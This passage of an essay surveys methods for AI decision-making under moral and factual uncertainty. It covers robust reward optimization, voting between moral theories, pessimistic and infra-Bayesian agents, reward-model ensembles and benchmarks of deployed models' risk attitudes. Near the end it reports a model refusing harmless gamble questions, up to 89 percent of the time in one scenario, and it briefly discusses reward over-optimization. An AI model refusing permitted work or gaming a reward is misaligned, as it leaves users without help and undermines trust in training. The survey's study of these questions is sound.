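This is maxmin with a particular set of credences. In the 100-unit example, with credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1, the worst 5 percent always falls on whichever hypothesis gives the lower score, so the agent acts as if its credence in hypothesis 1 could be as low as 0.6λ. It splits the budget evenly if λ is below 5/6 and gives everything to project A if λ is above it. Raising λ from 0.83 to 0.84 looks like a small adjustment, but it shifts 50 units.

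In the first test, an agent maintained ageing factory machines with expensive parts. At each of four stages, it could replace the parts or do nothing. Doing nothing cost little on average but carried a growing chance of a very high cost. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions and used α = 0.99. It never replaced parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return and greatly improved the worst cases.

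The model treats uncertainty about how much damage a worn machine will do as uncertainty about the reward function, although the amount of damage is a matter of fact. The rule also counts replacing parts at random as protection, because it scores a policy by its expected return under each hypothesis, as the ex-ante version of the smooth rule does.

The second test is closer to uncertainty about values. The agent saw one demonstration on a grid, where the demonstrator kept to white squares and avoided red ones. From this, the agent couldn't tell how bad red was. At λ = 1 it took a shortcut through red. At λ = 0 its route depended on how "worst" was defined. When the agent measured its return against the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. When it considered only its own return, it crossed a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route had more of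 them.

Brown and colleagues found that their method beat an earlier maxmin method and a risk-neutral one on both average and worst-case return. But they calculated these returns using the agent's own credences, and their method was built to optimize returns under those credences. The comparison shows that the optimization works, but it can't show that an agent with mistaken credences would do well.

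The original method can handle thousands of states in a few minutes on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapted it to a training method that improves a policy gradually. The paper reports significant gains over other ways of learning from demonstrations when there are few demonstrations and the reward is highly ambiguous.

### Votes between moral theories

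The reward functions in those tests shared a scale, but moral theories may not. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* therefore has theories vote on actions. In Nash voting, which is different from Nash bargaining, each theory has the same budget of votes and casts some of them for or against each action at every step. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn how to vote by competing with one another.

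The researchers tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. In one version the agent has three options, and X people stand on the main track:

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

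Utilitarianism here counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting. Apart from a few artefacts of training, agents using Nash voting never chose to divert, even when X was large and diverting looks like a good compromise. Whichever theory had slightly more credence put all its votes on its preferred option and won. In a simpler version with two options, the theory with more credence won however many people were in danger. The number mattered only when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, because a theory could then benefit from saving votes.

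The alternative, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores by how much they vary across the agent's decisions, then weights them by credence and adds them up, with no tactical voting. This method produced the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and the number of people in danger always mattered.

Variance voting can also change its choice when an option that both theories rank last is added. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track. Utilitarianism scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. If the agent rescales within this one decision and has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, it diverts. Now suppose it could also cause a disaster that utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. This increases the variance of utilitarianism's scores so much that, after rescaling, the gap between −1 and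 −5 almost disappears, and the agent does nothing. The agents in the experiments made the same kind of switch, but Nash voting wasn't affected.

These tests involve uncertainty about values, but they provide little evidence about hedging in the strict sense. Variance voting maximizes expected value after a particular normalization, and it chooses the compromise because that option has the highest average score, as in the Miners case. With ten people on the main track and equal credences, diverting scores best even without the adjustment, at −1.5 against −2.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing. Nash voting isn't a hedge either, since it picks one side's preferred outcome.

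### Credences that change with the action

Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot adjusts its credences separately for each action. Suppose it starts with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It lacks the computing power to predict what saving the insulin would achieve, so utilitarianism gets a reliability of 0.1 for that action, while every other reliability is 1.

One rule multiplies each credence by the reliability and rescales. For saving the insulin, this gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.13. A second rule takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability before rescaling, which gives utilitarianism 0.2. Szabo and Modgil call the second rule risk-averse because high reliability in one respect can't make up for low reliability in another.

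In their example, saving the insulin scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 on utilitarianism and 3 on deontology. Under the second rule, saving the insulin is worth 0.2 and saving the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have saved the patient under the original credences, which give values of 0.6 and 1.2.

Another of their examples shows how the adjustment can overrule a unanimous verdict. The second theory is now a form of utilitarianism that follows rules in ordinary cases and calculates only when the rules run out:

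| | Saving the insulin | Saving the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Score on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Score on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin scores one point higher under both theories, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They think the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

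A less favourable explanation is that the patient's total comes mostly from the theory with the larger scores. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the insulin then wins, 1 to 0. Ordinary expected value doesn't depend on a theory's zero point in this way. The paper is about values and proves general results, but it has no experiment showing that such a robot makes better choices.

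### Pessimism about facts

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that is unsure how the world works. The agent considers its models of the world from most to least probable, keeping each one until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If its models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent and β is 0.95, it plans for the worst case among the first three.

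A pessimistic agent explores little, so this one can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor. It defers if the mentor's expected reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a suitable class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if they don't describe the event. The mentor can still cause it.

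Nobody can run the agent exactly in general, because the calculations are intractable. The proofs also assume that the agent's set of world models includes the true one and that the agent keeps receiving rewards it can learn from, but an agent unsure whether happiness or virtue matters gets no such feedback.

Applied to value hypotheses, β would set a threshold for which hypotheses the agent considers. In the 100-unit example, suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1. If β were below 0.6, the agent would ignore hypothesis 2 and give all 100 units to A. If β were 0.6 or above, it would consider both hypotheses and split the units evenly, without using the credences any further.

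Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, instead trained agents to avoid ambiguity. Their agent uses an ensemble whose members tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and it learns from experience how to respond to that disagreement. In experiments with simple decision problems, the agents became sensitive to ambiguity. As the members see more data, their predictions converge and the agent becomes less cautious. This uncertainty is also about facts rather than values.

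In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider an ideal agent whose hypotheses may stop making predictions partway through. The missing probability could mean that the agent dies, or that it knows nothing about what comes next. They develop the second reading with tools from imprecise probability. For ordinary rewards, it gives the same values as the standard formula. Their work is theoretical and concerns uncertainty about facts rather than values.

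### Infra-Bayesian agents

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by AI safety researchers, an agent averages over the uncertainties it can put probabilities on and assumes the worst about the rest. Its update rule is meant to prevent the reversals that can occur under maxmin. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent still counts the value its plan would have earned there, adding it to the plan's score as a fixed amount.

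In the V1–V3 example, an ordinary maxmin agent switches from project 2 to project 1 after learning that V3 is false. Both projects would have earned 10 points under V3, so the infra-Bayesian agent adds 10q to the value of each, where q is the credence V3 had. Project 2 is then worth 10(2/3 − q) + 10q, or 6.67 whatever q is. Project 1 is worth 3.33 + 10q, which could be as low as 3.33. The agent therefore stays with project 2 and has no reason to avoid learning whether V3 is true. But a payoff under a hypothesis it knows to be false still affects its choice, so it gives up what Siniscalchi calls consequentialism.

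In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems without changing states, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first checked that the agent matches an ordinary Bayesian agent when it has probabilities for everything. In the next test, it chose between an arm that pays out between 30 and 70 percent of the time and one that pays out between 40 and 80 percent. It always picked the second, which guarantees a payout rate of at least 40 percent. The Bayesian agents it beat were each certain of one extreme combination of payout rates. The researchers say a Bayesian agent that considered all combinations equally likely would also have picked the second arm.

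In the most informative test, agents chose between two arms. One gave 1 point 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent of the time, but the agents didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 70 percent arm was a trap that occasionally took away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether it was. Regret was summed over the whole run.

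| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution saved it 600 points when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the danger. When the world was almost always safe and the Bayesian agent estimated the risk accurately, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39 points through caution and had about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian agent.

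The test makes the Bayesian agent look more fragile than it is. The results imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses about 9.6 points on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better arm gives up 0.4 points in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4 percent. The agent that failed had started with an estimate of 1 percent when the true chance was 99 percent. A designer worried about such mistakes could raise the prior on a risky world to 5 percent and keep maximizing expected value.

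All of this uncertainty is about facts, and the catastrophe has an agreed score of −1,000. An agent with several value hypotheses might also be unsure whether the outcome is a catastrophe.

### Reward models and groups of raters

Developers can hedge when they train a language model by scoring each answer with several reward models instead of one. They then use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three give another answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.7, but the second has the higher minimum. The second also ranks higher if the penalty is half the standard deviation, because the first then scores about 0.56 and the second stays at 0.6.

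Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce over-optimization but don't remove it. The reward models tend to share mistakes, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement. If all three overrate long answers, even the lowest score will be too high. Hedging across value hypotheses has the same weakness when every hypothesis leaves something out. Disagreement between the reward models mostly reflects uncertainty about how raters would judge an answer. That is a question of fact about people, though developers use raters' judgments as a guide to values.

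Maxmin training addresses a different problem, which is that groups of raters can have different preferences. Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024 to learn a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. Suppose 90 percent of raters belong to one group and 10 percent to another. A policy that scores 0.9 with the larger group and 0.2 with the smaller one averages 0.83 across all raters, while a policy that scores 0.7 and 0.6 averages 0.69. Maxmin selects the second policy because its lowest group score is higher, even though its average is 0.14 lower.

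Maxmin training makes that tradeoff to be fair to different groups of people, each of which may be certain of its views. So evidence that it helps minorities is not evidence that an AI should use maxmin when it is unsure what is right.

### How deployed models treat gambles

Language models already make choices under uncertainty for their users. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the models' attitudes to risk, mostly by having them choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller payoff. In the basic task, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The amount at which a model switches to the sure option shows how much it values the gamble. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on this scale.

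OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that point. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Newer models from most other developers are also more neutral and less sensitive to wording. Older models could generally calculate expected value too, but the details of a story more often overrode that calculation.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the leading models. Its switching point also varied more when the researchers repeated a question, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against 0.03 or less for three other leading models. The beneficiary mattered to it as well:

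| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Models that were risk-neutral over tokens weren't always risk-neutral at larger stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when gambles were worth about $10 on average, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8 percent below the gamble's expected value. For Opus 5, that discount grew from about 5 percent at $10 to 15 percent at $10 million.

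The researchers also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, and Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one, an AI can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose the sure 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, offered a sure 34 instead, worked out the average and took the gamble.

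The benchmark counts Opus 5's answer as risk aversion, but the model's explanation was about values. A model that doesn't think more autonomy is better has no reason to maximize it, whatever its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate attitudes to risk from how much a model values each extra unit. They also warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

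Opus 5.5, the next version, often refused to answer. It always refused when the tokens were for itself and had no stated use, and it refused 69 percent of the time when they were for a human. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter, so the refusals are poor evidence of how cautious the model is.

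These gambles all involve uncertainty about facts. The models never had to divide something between two accounts of what matters, so a model that is neutral about tokens might or might not hedge between values. If MacAskill and Ord are right that uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values should be treated the same way, the trend towards neutrality suggests that newer models would hedge less.

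Whether that would be a fault depends partly on who the model is working for. In their 2024 work on risk alignment, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán examined what attitude to risk an AI agent should have. Mikaelson and colleagues, including Clatterbuck, draw on that work to argue that an agent is misaligned if it takes more or less risk than suits its user's goals, which would mean that no single degree of caution is right for every agent.

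### How models handle conflicts of value

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked at conflicts of value more directly, in a smaller test of 91 prompts. In these prompts, objectives conflict, people with a legitimate stake disagree, or the model lacks information it needs. In one example of a conflict, a security expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. A good reply might ask what the expert has permission to test, or offer a safer version. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 replies from four models recognized the problem and dealt with it properly. Counting partial successes raised the figure to 27.2 percent.

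The prompts were synthetic, and Bao and colleagues present the test as a demonstration rather than an estimate of how often models fail. The test also mixes missing facts with disagreements about values. Still, a model that doesn't detect a conflict can't hedge against resolving it wrongly and won't request clarification.

Developers' written guidance may matter more here than any formula. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment under moral uncertainty, and Opus 5's reply about autonomy reads like an attempt to do that. But the benchmark's researchers didn't test whether the guidance caused the reply, and they say they are very unsure why some models weigh such considerations more than others.
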